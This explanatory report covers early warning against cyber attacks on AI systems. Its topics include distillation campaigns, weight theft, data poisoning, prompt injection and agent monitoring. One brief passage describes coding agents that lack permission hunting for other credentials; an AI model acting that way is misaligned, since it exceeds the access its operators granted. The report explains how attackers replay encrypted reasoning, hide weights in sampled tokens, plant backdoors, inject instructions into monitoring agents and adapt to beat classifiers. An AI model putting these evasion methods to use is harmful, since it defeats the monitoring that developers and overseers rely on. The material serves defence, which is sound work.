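# Early warning systems for cyber threats against AI

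## What an early warning system for AI has to do

An early warning system for AI detects signs of an attack on AI systems, assesses them, tells the people at risk and prompts them to act before the attack does harm. The idea comes from weather services and disaster agencies, which warn of floods, storms and tsunamis, and from intelligence services, which have tried since the early Cold War to warn governments of surprise military attacks. Companies that build or run AI face a comparable problem. Someone may be preparing to steal, corrupt or take over their systems, and the preparations sometimes leave traces.

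Attacks on AI seldom target a model alone. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is made up of learned numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, take in and produce text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, database or command line, so that it can carry out tasks with little supervision. All of these depend on training data, software libraries and specialised chips. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) divide AI systems into learned models, data, software, the run-time environment in which a model operates, and hardware. They argue that conventional security assessments often miss risks specific to AI.

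### What attackers want, and how they get it

Conventional intruders break into one machine, raise their privileges, move on to the next and carry data away. Attackers have further aims when the target is an AI system. Some want the model's weights, since a copy spares them the cost of training and lets them strip out the developer's safeguards. Others want training data, which may hold personal records or trade secrets. Some steal computing time because the chips are expensive to rent. Others take control of an agent to use the access its owner has granted it, such as the ability to read company email. Some want to change how the system behaves. Smith and Ingram mention slowing it down, flooding its output with false alarms and degrading its accuracy.

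Weight theft means copying the weights from wherever the owner keeps them. In a distillation attack, the attacker seeks much of the same value without copying the weights, by training a rival model on answers taken from another company's model without permission, usually through many accounts. Model extraction is a wider term for any attempt to reconstruct a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. Attacks on a finished model can also expose its training data. Smith and Ingram reproduce experiments in which researchers recovered recognisable faces from a facial recognition model.

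In data poisoning, an attacker plants training data that changes how the model behaves. A crude version flips labels, for example by marking harmless samples as malicious. A subtler version installs a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a hidden trigger is present. Smith and Ingram describe an experiment in which a model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it.

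Prompt injection is text placed where an AI system will read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could leak data through the documents the assistant consulted. In jailbreaking, a related attack, the user writes the manipulative prompt to get past a model's safeguards.

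A compromised model or package carries hostile code or hidden behaviour to everyone who downloads it. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package named torchtriton to the Python Package Index, a public library of code. Test builds of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, relied on a legitimate component of the same name, and the standard installer installed the attacker's copy instead. That copy sent out user names, network addresses and files from home directories. In early 2024 more than 100 malicious models were discovered on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They exploited Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when someone loads the file.

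The remaining kind, intrusion into the machines that run models, is ordinary hacking. The intruder may copy the weights, alter them or run other jobs on the chips.

An early warning system for AI has to cover both new weaknesses and old ones, because these attacks exploit both. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's assessment, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), classes a weakness as an AI vulnerability if it arises only because of AI, and otherwise as a software vulnerability. By that test, prompt injection is an AI vulnerability, while stealing model weights with a stolen password is an ordinary security problem.

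It is hard to tell from recorded attacks which kind deserves more attention. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers who already have access to a network often find a plain cyber attack more practical than the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 recorded attacks, of which 53.6% exploited weaknesses in the model, 35.2% in the data and 11.2% in the deployment. The paper also notes that many attacks go unreported or surface only after deployment. Because these shares cover only recorded attacks, a security team would be unwise to divide its monitoring in the same proportions.

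### Warning, prevention, detection and response

Prevention, such as encrypting model weights or limiting what an agent may do, makes an attack harder whether or not anyone is planning one. Detection finds an attack under way, and incident response contains and repairs the damage. Early warning concerns a particular threat and comes before the harm.

In practice, the boundaries depend on which harm is being considered. An alarm about an intruder in a developer's network detects the intrusion, but it is also an early warning of the theft of model weights that might follow. An incident at one company can also warn others, because responders collect indicators of compromise, which are recorded traces that others can search for, such as a network address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file). The usual response to a warning is to take a preventive measure sooner than planned.

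The line between types of warning is also blurred in military intelligence. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) separates strategic warning, the earliest judgement that an attack is probable, from tactical warning, which comes when the attacking forces are already moving and radar or front-line troops can detect them. Strategic warning may come months ahead and need not give a date. Grabo asks which label would fit a warning of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia issued on the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before the tanks crossed the border, and leaves the question open.

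She distinguishes more strictly between an indicator and an indication. An indicator is a step that an adversary should or may take while preparing to attack, and analysts list such steps in advance so they can watch for them. An indication is evidence that the step is actually happening. Signal is the more general term for any observation that makes an attack seem more or less likely, such as a burst of similar queries from new accounts. For example, "the attacker tries out stolen passwords on a small scale" would go on a list of indicators, while a failed login at two in the morning with a password that the company retired last year is a signal. Despite its name, an indicator of compromise is a trace of an attack that has already happened somewhere, not a predicted step.

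Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it concerns. PrepareCenter's *Early Warning Systems* includes time in its definition, since people must be able to act early enough to reduce the possible harm. When the threat is theft of a model's weights, lead time can be very short. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which can be copied in about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit per second, or 13 minutes at ten. If the first signal is the transfer itself, the lead time cannot exceed the copying time, and each minute the alert waits in a queue shortens it. Defenders would have most of three days if the first signal were instead an offer to sell the password used in the theft, made three days before the transfer and passed on to them at once.

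### The four parts, applied to a stolen credential

Disaster agencies divide early warning into four parts. *Early warning system*, a definition published by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists them as knowledge of the risk; detection, monitoring, analysis and forecasting of the hazard; communication of warnings by an official source; and preparedness to respond. It also calls for a feedback mechanism so that the system improves with use.

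Suppose a thief has copied an engineer's access token from the engineer's laptop. The token is a string of characters that works like a password, and it opens the storage where a developer keeps its models.

An early warning system starts with knowledge of the risk, because a developer cannot monitor a token it has forgotten. The developer needs a list of which tokens open the model store, which models are in it, who would want them and what their loss would cost. Many organisations do not have this knowledge. Researchers interviewed five firms in insurance, banking and media for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's assessment. Some were unaware of the AI in their own operations, and others saw the risk but lacked the expertise to assess it. Five interviews from 2024 are too few to establish how common these problems are, but they illustrate how this knowledge can be missing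 altogether.

An early warning system has to monitor activity both outside and inside the organization. Outside, someone may notice a stolen access token for sale on a criminal forum. Inside, the storage logs may record a login from an unfamiliar network, then a request to list every file, then a large download. Each of these events can have an innocent explanation, since engineers travel and training jobs move large files. All three within an hour, from a token that normally reads one small folder, are much stronger evidence of an attack.

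Communication means getting that case to someone with the authority to cancel the token. UNDRR asks for warnings that are authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable, with information on likelihood and impact. The sender would name the token and what it opens, explain why they are suspicious and how confident they are, and recommend cancelling it immediately. If an outside researcher found the token on the forum, they would first have to reach the company, and they may not know whom to call.

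Responding then depends on preparation. Someone must be on duty on a Sunday night who can cancel the token, knows which legitimate jobs will stop as a result, and has a replacement ready. Without a replacement, that person has a strong reason to wait until Monday.

UNDRR cautions that a failure in one part, or poor coordination among the parts, could make the whole system fail. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) treats all four parts as equally important and considers a system effective only if people act on it. In the credential example, good logs help little if the alert goes to an unread mailbox. The disaster model falls short because it was built for threats such as floods, which don't react to warnings. A thief who suspects discovery may speed up, switch to another token or stage a distraction, and the study of military surprise is more useful for dealing with such opponents.

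### How warnings fail with the signals in hand

The classic case is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, found that signals of the attack had existed beforehand. Some were lost in noise, the mass of other signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Ordinary bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy rules kept still others from people who could have used them. No one at the centre had combined the signals. The foreword to her book says the danger lies in "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely".

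Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, came to a similar view. She writes that so-called warning failures usually result more from inaccurate or incomplete analysis of the available information than from gaps in collection. In the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the analysts who covered the Soviet Union and Berlin worked largely apart from those who covered Latin America, and for the most part neither group saw that Soviet expectations over Berlin might be connected to Cuba. An AI company can unintentionally create the same division by having one team look for abusive customer accounts and another look for intruders on the network.

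Delivery is the other weak point. Grabo treats it as an axiom that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and he knows he has been warned. Her main illustration is the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950. On 3 October Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that their forces would enter the war if US and UN troops crossed the 38th parallel. From about 26 October American units were in contact with Chinese soldiers, taking prisoners and identifying their formations. On 15 November an interagency committee reached a judgement that Grabo considers a substantial warning, though it could have been clearer and louder. Nobody halted the advance towards the Yalu river or prepared a defence, and the main Chinese offensive began on 26 November.

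Such breaks can occur at several points. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* draws on a chain that Mahnken proposed, in which the intelligence service observes or misses an enemy's action, analysts interpret it correctly or incorrectly, decision-makers choose whether to act, and their action is right or wrong. On Wohlstetter's account, Pearl Harbor was mainly a failure of interpretation, whereas in Korea analysts were roughly correct but decision-makers did not act. Korea is therefore hard to classify as either a success or a failure, and Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, challenges that two-way classification of warnings in general.

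This evidence is only a partial guide to AI. The cases are few and all military, and scholars chose them because somebody was surprised. Hindsight also makes the evidence look stronger than it was. Grabo observes that investigators after a crisis make much of any fragment that pointed the right way, however weak or contradictory it looked when it arrived. Her finding also comes from settings where a large collection effort was already bringing in spies' reports, photographs and intercepts. A company that keeps no record of what its AI agents do, or deletes its logs after a week, may fail at the first link of Mahnken's chain. Even so, buying more sensors will not by itself produce warnings for AI either.

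### What is different about AI

An attack on an AI system can look like ordinary use, with no malicious file or break-in. A customer who sends a model ten thousand questions about chemistry may be a student, a company testing a product, or a competitor collecting answers for distillation. When each query is harmless on its own, the evidence lies in the pattern across accounts and weeks, which is harder to collect and far easier to dismiss as innocent. Prompt injection is also hard to detect, because the hostile material is plain language and an ordinary virus scanner has nothing to match. Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that defenders of AI need new types of indicators of compromise.

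A conventional warning often ends with an instruction to install an update, but some weaknesses in AI systems have no patch. Language models take in instructions and content as the same kind of text, and no update reliably makes them ignore commands hidden in the content. A poisoned model has no faulty line of code to correct, so its owner may have to retrain or replace it. Even flaws with a known remedy can persist. Keras, a library for building models, added a safe mode against hostile code in model files, but Smith and Ingram report that it still loads the older, vulnerable code when a file comes from an older version, so an attacker can get around the safe mode by supplying an old-style file. Malicious models that used the Pickle weakness were still turning up on Hugging Face in early 2025, a year after the first hundred. Warnings about such weaknesses must therefore recommend something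 other than a patch, such as withdrawing an agent's access to a database or refusing files in a certain format. If a model's weights are stolen, the company cannot cancel the copy as it would a stolen password, so almost all the value of a warning lies in the time before the copy is complete.

An agent can also be both victim and attacker. For example, a company's agent may read incoming invoices and have access to the accounts database. If someone hides instructions in an invoice, the agent may start sending supplier records to an outside address, using its own valid credentials on a machine where it is supposed to be. The attack on the company's agent is then also an attack on the suppliers, so the company and the suppliers both need a warning. Stopping the agent also stops the payment of invoices.

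The problem also affects the warning system. According to Smith and Ingram, a typical use of agents is to analyse network logs, spot anomalies and start countermeasures autonomously. Logs contain text that outsiders can influence, such as the user name in a failed login. An attacker can use that text to give instructions to the agent that is supposed to raise the alarm.

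## Signals inside an AI developer or operator

An organisation that trains or runs AI can look for signs of attack in its own records. The most useful are records of requests to its models, access to model weight files, changes to training data and actions by its agents. The organisation can also plant decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. These sources differ widely in how much harmless activity they pick up and how early they warn of an attack.

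### Use of the model interface

Software usually accesses a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a request and returns the model's answer. For each request, the developer can log the account, time, network address, model and length, and often the text. Sign-up records add an email address, payment method and sign-up date.

A developer can detect distillation from the pattern of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude, the company's model, to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow capability that would be valuable for training another model.

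Anthropic used patterns in account activity and metadata to accuse three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the DeepSeek campaign, accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which spreads requests across accounts so that more get through and no account stands out. Investigators then used request metadata, such as where a request came from, to trace the activity to particular researchers. Moonshot used several types of accounts and several access routes, which made the connection harder to see, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap.

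Each of these links can have an innocent explanation. A software company may spread its requests over several accounts for reliability and pay for them all with one card. A university class shares a network address, and researchers who benchmark a model send thousands of nearly identical prompts. The case for distillation is much stronger when shared payment, synchronised timing and repetitive prompts occur together.

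Some warning signs appear on an account's first day. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. It also recommends comparing each subscription with the amount of use it gets, since the accused companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. These checks don't require access to the text of prompts. They will also flag a legitimate firm that moves a finished product from another provider and brings all its traffic on the first day.

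A limit on each account's volume would catch only some campaigns. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, put 770,609 exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, or about 280 per account per day. But Xiaomi's traffic averaged only about 13 requests per account per day, and one Moonshot operation averaged fewer than six. An office worker could easily send more. Some accounts were probably much busier than these averages, but an alarm set low enough to catch the Moonshot accounts would go off for a large share of ordinary customers.

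Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. Real customers had written those requests for their own work, so the text would not have revealed much either. The accounts were more revealing because they belonged to a proxy service, which resells access to models in countries where the developer does not offer them. Such services open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so a link to a proxy network does not show that a particular request was part of an attack.

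OpenAI's main case of 2026 involved a more distinctive trace, encrypted blocks copied from one conversation into another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract protected reasoning, the model's record of working through a task, which OpenAI leaves out of the final answer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI sends this record to the customer's software as an encrypted block, and the software returns the block with the next request. The attackers put a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek used a similar replay method against Claude.

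A developer can log which account and conversation produced each encrypted block. If the block later appears in a different account or conversation, the developer has a specific reason to investigate, even if the attempt to reuse it fails. Some reuse is harmless, such as when a company's software pools several accounts or resumes an old conversation under a new identifier. But this signal should flag far less ordinary use than a count of requests does.

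OpenAI traced the activity back to 1 July 2026, when its volume was low. More than three weeks later, on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests with the extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, though not all of the requests succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July, three days after the surge.

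Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. The prompts told Gemini to keep its internal reasoning in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The report does not give the number of accounts involved or explain how Google linked the prompts.

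| Accused party | Traffic reported | Accounts reported | How far the campaign had gone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | No separate count | Traffic already traceable to individual researchers | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds | Had moved on to reconstructing Claude's reasoning | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | No separate count | Still active, before release of the model in training | Anthropic, February |
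| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days | Over 1,500 | Saved user sessions already replayed through Claude | Anthropic, September |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Answers already used to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Claude's answers already reaching Kimi customers | Anthropic, September |
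| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days | No count | Working pipeline for extracting reasoning | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days | 273 in one ten-day operation | Extracted reasoning already being cleaned for training | Anthropic, September |
| Partly people linked to Moonshot AI | 16,000 extraction requests in two days | Over 4,000, in a cluster of over 15,000 | Stopped three days after the surge | Tom's Hardware and The Tribune |
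| Unnamed | Over 100,000 prompts | No count | Recognised in real time | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

The counts are hard to compare because the companies measured different things over different periods, but they show that detection often came late. The three campaigns in Anthropic's February document had run for weeks to months, according to its head of threat intelligence in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Even MiniMax, whose campaign Anthropic considers an early detection, had made more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

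Distillation does its damage gradually, so a late warning can still prevent some of it. The best chance of an early warning may come while the attacker is testing techniques. One lab that Anthropic does not name sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. A run of varied and mostly failed extraction attempts is therefore worth investigating, even though little has been lost yet.

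Security researchers leave similar traces. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers tested a replay attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, as the low-volume activity against OpenAI began. They used a weaker model to write out the encrypted reasoning of a stronger one from the same company. An analyst who saw replay attempts in those weeks could not have assumed they came from a competitor.

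When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation before it acts, so that it can remove them together. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). It has also made extraction harder. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports an internal test in which automated attacks recovered earlier reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. The test measured whether the defence holds, not how often OpenAI would notice an attempt.

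Some distillation leaves no trace that the developer can connect to it. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other applications. In such cases, the developer sees only the original users' requests. Third-party routing services also hide where requests come from. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had masked their source this way. Developers can share what they see (covered in a later section), but only if someone has kept a usable record.

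The evidence about who was responsible is weaker than the evidence of coordination. OpenAI could not tell whether one actor was behind all the July activity. It attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. A developer can still act on a group of coordinated fraudulent accounts without knowing who runs it.

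Privacy limits how far investigators can look. The traffic relayed from Chinese developers to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people who did not know that Anthropic was receiving it. Anyone who reads suspicious prompts to confirm an attack will also read such material. Developers can reduce the intrusion by examining payment, timing and volume first, and reading prompts only from accounts that already look linked. Developers can also check customers' identities, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail these checks, but the checks burden honest customers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access.

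Companies that only use a model should also monitor their API traffic. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters group stole AI API keys during their intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The owner of a key can log the network address, time and cost of every request. Steady overnight use from an unfamiliar network would be suspicious, unless the company had just started a new automated job. This signal appears only after a key has been stolen, but it may appear well before the company receives its bill.

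### Access to the weights

A developer's storage system can record which account read which weight file, from which machine, and how many bytes were transferred. Developers usually split a large model into many files, and every server that runs the model loads all of them when it starts, so a complete read is routine for those servers. The same read from an engineer's personal account, or from a machine with no scheduled job, needs an explanation.

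Unusual reads of a stored model have many harmless causes. Servers restart after faults, backup software copies everything, and evaluation teams load new versions at short notice. Matching each read against a list of approved jobs removes many of these false alarms, provided staff keep the list up to date. Changes in permissions can give earlier warning, since an intruder may need to grant an account access to the model store before reading anything. But administrators make such changes every day, so a grant of access is weak evidence of an intrusion unless unusual activity follows.

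Intruders with administrative rights may also erase the logs. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends tamper-proof logging as one of several infrastructure defences for AI developers. A simple version immediately sends each entry to a separate system where the model store's administrators cannot change or delete it. A sudden stop in entries is also a warning sign, though a broken network connection causes the same gap.

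Network equipment can also reveal the theft, because it records where data goes and how much leaves. Encryption doesn't hide the volume, and a terabyte sent to an address the company has never used is hard to miss. This signal appears only after copying has begun, but developers can gain time by capping the total rate at which data may leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put early controls of this kind in place.

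The 500-billion-parameter model described earlier takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If the developer caps outgoing data at 20 megabits per second, copying the model out takes about four days and 15 hours. Ordinary service can still fit under this cap because text takes up little data. A system that generates 200,000 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, roughly four bytes in English) sends out about 6.4 megabits per second.

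The calculation assumes that the thief wants an exact copy. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the transfer time to about 28 hours. A patient thief could instead send the full file at one megabit per second, which would take 93 days but might never trigger an alarm on volume. The cap must also cover every outbound network connection. Research clusters often need to move large datasets, and a thief will look for any uncapped connection they have. A cap also can't stop an employee from carrying the file out on a disk.

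A subtler attack hides the weights in the model's answers. Language models choose each token partly at random, often from several plausible options. An attacker who controls the server can use those choices to encode the weights, a few bits at a time, in text that reads normally and leaves by the approved route. Neither the destination nor the volume of traffic would look unusual.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers themselves. A trusted machine reruns the request and compares its tokens with those the server sent. Small numerical differences between computers can change a token without any tampering, so the method estimates how much variation is normal. On a model with 30 billion parameters, it reduced the information an attacker could get out to less than 0.5%, with a false positive rate of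 0.01%. The paper equates this to slowing the theft more than 200-fold. Even if a thief could fill the entire 20-megabit allowance with hidden data, a 200-fold slowdown would lengthen the theft from four and a half days to about two and a half years.

The result is promising, but the researchers tested open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the one in the calculation above. The developer must also keep prompts and answers long enough to rerun them, and pay for the extra computing. If a customer's contract forbids the developer from storing their text, the check would be difficult to apply unless it ran immediately.

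Hardware could reduce the number of places that need watching. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports the areas that more than 20 AI leaders, officials and other experts identified as most in need of work. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict that the paper discloses. The ten most important areas included hardware enclaves that protect weights while a model is running and tamper-resistant modules that hold them. Such modules would make an unexpected read of the weights a much stronger signal, because fewer machines would have any reason to handle them in readable form.

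### Training data and pipelines

Data poisoning can give developers the longest lead time of any attack in this section, because months may pass between when an attacker plants bad data and when a model trained on it is released. Developers can rarely use that time because there is so little poisoned material to find. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed about the same as the models grew, so the poisoned share of the training data shrank.

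Random inspection is a poor way to find poisoned documents. Suppose a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones. Reviewers who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. They would have to read about 277,000 for a 50% chance, and would still have to recognise the document as malicious.

Provenance records can help a developer detect tampering with training data. For each file, the developer logs where it came from, when it arrived, who or what has processed it, and its hash. Software computes the hash again before training starts, and a mismatch is suspicious if no approved change explains it. A sudden rise in documents from newly registered websites is also suspicious, as is a group of code repositories that all contain the same odd phrase.

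Ordinary data work produces many of the same signs as tampering. Engineers remove duplicates, convert formats and download newer versions of websites, and each step changes the data's hash. Popular phrases and licence notices appear in thousands of unrelated repositories. Engineers who carefully record their own changes leave fewer unexplained ones to investigate.

A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since the developer collected it, and the content may have been malicious from the start. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The planted text let users get past the model's safeguards. A provenance record would have shown that the text came from a public repository. Filters that search for malicious content might have caught it,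 but an attacker who learns how a filter works can write material that passes.

Developers also need to log and review changes to the pipeline that turns raw data into a trained model, including changes to filter rules, training code, reward settings and instructions for human labellers. A change that weakens a filter just before a large batch of data arrives deserves attention, especially if the person who made it does not normally work on filters. Researchers routinely make small experimental changes, and requiring a second person to approve each one would slow their work. A developer could require this approval only for changes that affect a major training run.

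Tests of the finished model are a last chance to detect the attack before release. A drop in benchmark scores may indicate sabotage, although faulty code or poorly chosen data can also cause one. Hidden backdoors are harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as an American codebase and a particular company name that testers would be unlikely to use. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test the developer ran.

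### Deployed agents

An agent's log should show each tool call, the data sent with it, the destination, and what the agent had read just before. The last item matters most when investigators suspect prompt injection. If an agent that processes invoices sends a file to a new web address, the record of the call shows that something went wrong, and a record of the invoice it had just opened may show why.

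Operators can look for an AI agent using tools it has never needed for its task, contacting new addresses, or trying to read passwords or access tokens. They can also look for suspicious sequences of actions. Many agents routinely read web pages and send emails, but an email to a stranger seconds after the agent reads an unfamiliar page is more suspicious than either action alone.

Agents often behave unusually because companies use them for tasks whose steps nobody has written out in advance. An agent may try a new tool after an error or visit an unfamiliar site because its user asked an unfamiliar question. Agents with a narrow job are much easier to monitor. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked detailed permissions and auditing for agents third among their top priorities. A permission list also improves the signal, because the log records any attempt to use a forbidden tool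 as a blocked call.

The lead time is usually very short. If the first signal is a tool call that sends data out, the operator can respond only between the agent's request and its execution. Software can hold the call and ask a person to approve it. Requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so operators generally reserve it for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.

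Injection classifiers are smaller models that read a web page, email or document before the agent acts on it and estimate whether the text contains hostile instructions. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta combined such a classifier with a second model that checks whether the agent's reasoning still serves the user's goal. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks and attacks, the combination cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

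False alarms are one reason for such losses. For a 2025 paper on a classifier called PIGuard, Li, Liu and colleagues collected 339 harmless texts containing words common in injection attacks, such as "ignore". On these texts, the accuracy of leading classifiers fell to about 60%, not far above guessing. The test was deliberately hard, and most business documents contain fewer of these words. But a security company's agent might encounter them all day, because it routinely reads reports that quote attacks.

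Attackers who study a classifier can also get around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, also from 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including several classifiers. They adapted their attacks to each defence instead of using a fixed list, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The 1.75% in Meta's test is therefore a reasonable guide to how often attacks like those in AgentDojo succeed, but a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would.

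That makes a classifier more useful as a source of early signals than as the only barrier. A blocked injection is a near miss, and several in one week from documents sent by the same supplier suggest that someone is trying to find wording that works. The operator can then restrict the agent before the next attempt. How much false alarms obscure these signals depends on how common real attacks are, and a later section works through the calculation.

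Full agent logs are expensive to store and contain sensitive data. An agent that reads one megabyte of text per task and performs a million tasks a day produces a terabyte of logs daily, or 90 terabytes over three months. Those logs would hold copies of private emails and contracts, which makes them a target. One compromise is to delete the full text after a few days but keep tool names, destinations, times and hashes for longer. Investigators could still find an attack from two months ago, but they might not be able to read the instructions that started it.

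### Planted decoys

A decoy removes much of the doubt about harmless activity because nobody should be using it. A false credential looks like a working password or API key but opens nothing of value, and any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm. A developer can put one in a code repository or on an engineer's laptop. It can also place a false weight file in the model store, or give an agent a tool that none of its tasks require. A marked document contains a hidden link that contacts the company's server when someone opens it on a connected computer. (Honeypots that face the public internet are a separate matter, covered in the next section.)

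Thieves often test credentials soon after finding them, so a decoy credential can raise the alarm early. One operator in the ShinyHunters cases downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, automatically searched them for embedded keys and sent verified keys to a chat group in real time. A decoy key in one of those apps could have revealed the search as soon as the software tried it. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Defenders would have most of that time to respond if a decoy were triggered at the start of such an intrusion, but they might have no time if the decoy were in the last system the attackers reached.

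Decoy credentials and files still cause some false alarms. A company's own software may scan its code for exposed keys and test whatever it finds, and backup programs open every file. Staff can stumble on a decoy while looking for something else. Coding agents are a newer source of false alarms, since an agent that lacks permission for a task may search for another credential and try the decoy. That alert wouldn't indicate an intruder, but it would still be a valid warning about the agent's behavior.

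Decoys cost little, and they raise few privacy concerns because they record only the people and programs that touch them. They have to look real, because an attacker who examines a decoy key closely may recognise a common format. An employee who knows where the decoys are can avoid them, so they work better against insiders when fewer people know about them. However, this secrecy makes it more likely that the analyst on duty will mistake a real alarm for a fault.

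## Signals gathered outside the organisation

A developer's own logs record an attack only once it reaches that developer. By then, the attacker may have tried the same method on other people's servers, uploaded a malicious file to a public library or copied a technique from a research paper. Security companies and academics look for these earlier signs by running decoy servers, scanning the internet for exposed machines, checking public repositories, crawling web pages and following vulnerability reports.

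### Honeypots that imitate AI servers

A honeypot is a decoy system placed on the public internet for strangers to find. Like the internal decoys described earlier, it has no legitimate users. Many AI honeypots imitate Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama listens on a standard port (a numbered channel for network traffic) and has no password by default, so anyone who finds an exposed copy can use it.

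*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot called Ollure that imitates Ollama without running a model. Ollure lists models it does not have and returns correctly formatted answers and error messages. Web software normally replies much faster than a language model, so the researchers timed a real Ollama server and added similar delays. A visitor waits two to three seconds for an answer and more than eight minutes for a fake download of an 8-billion-parameter model.

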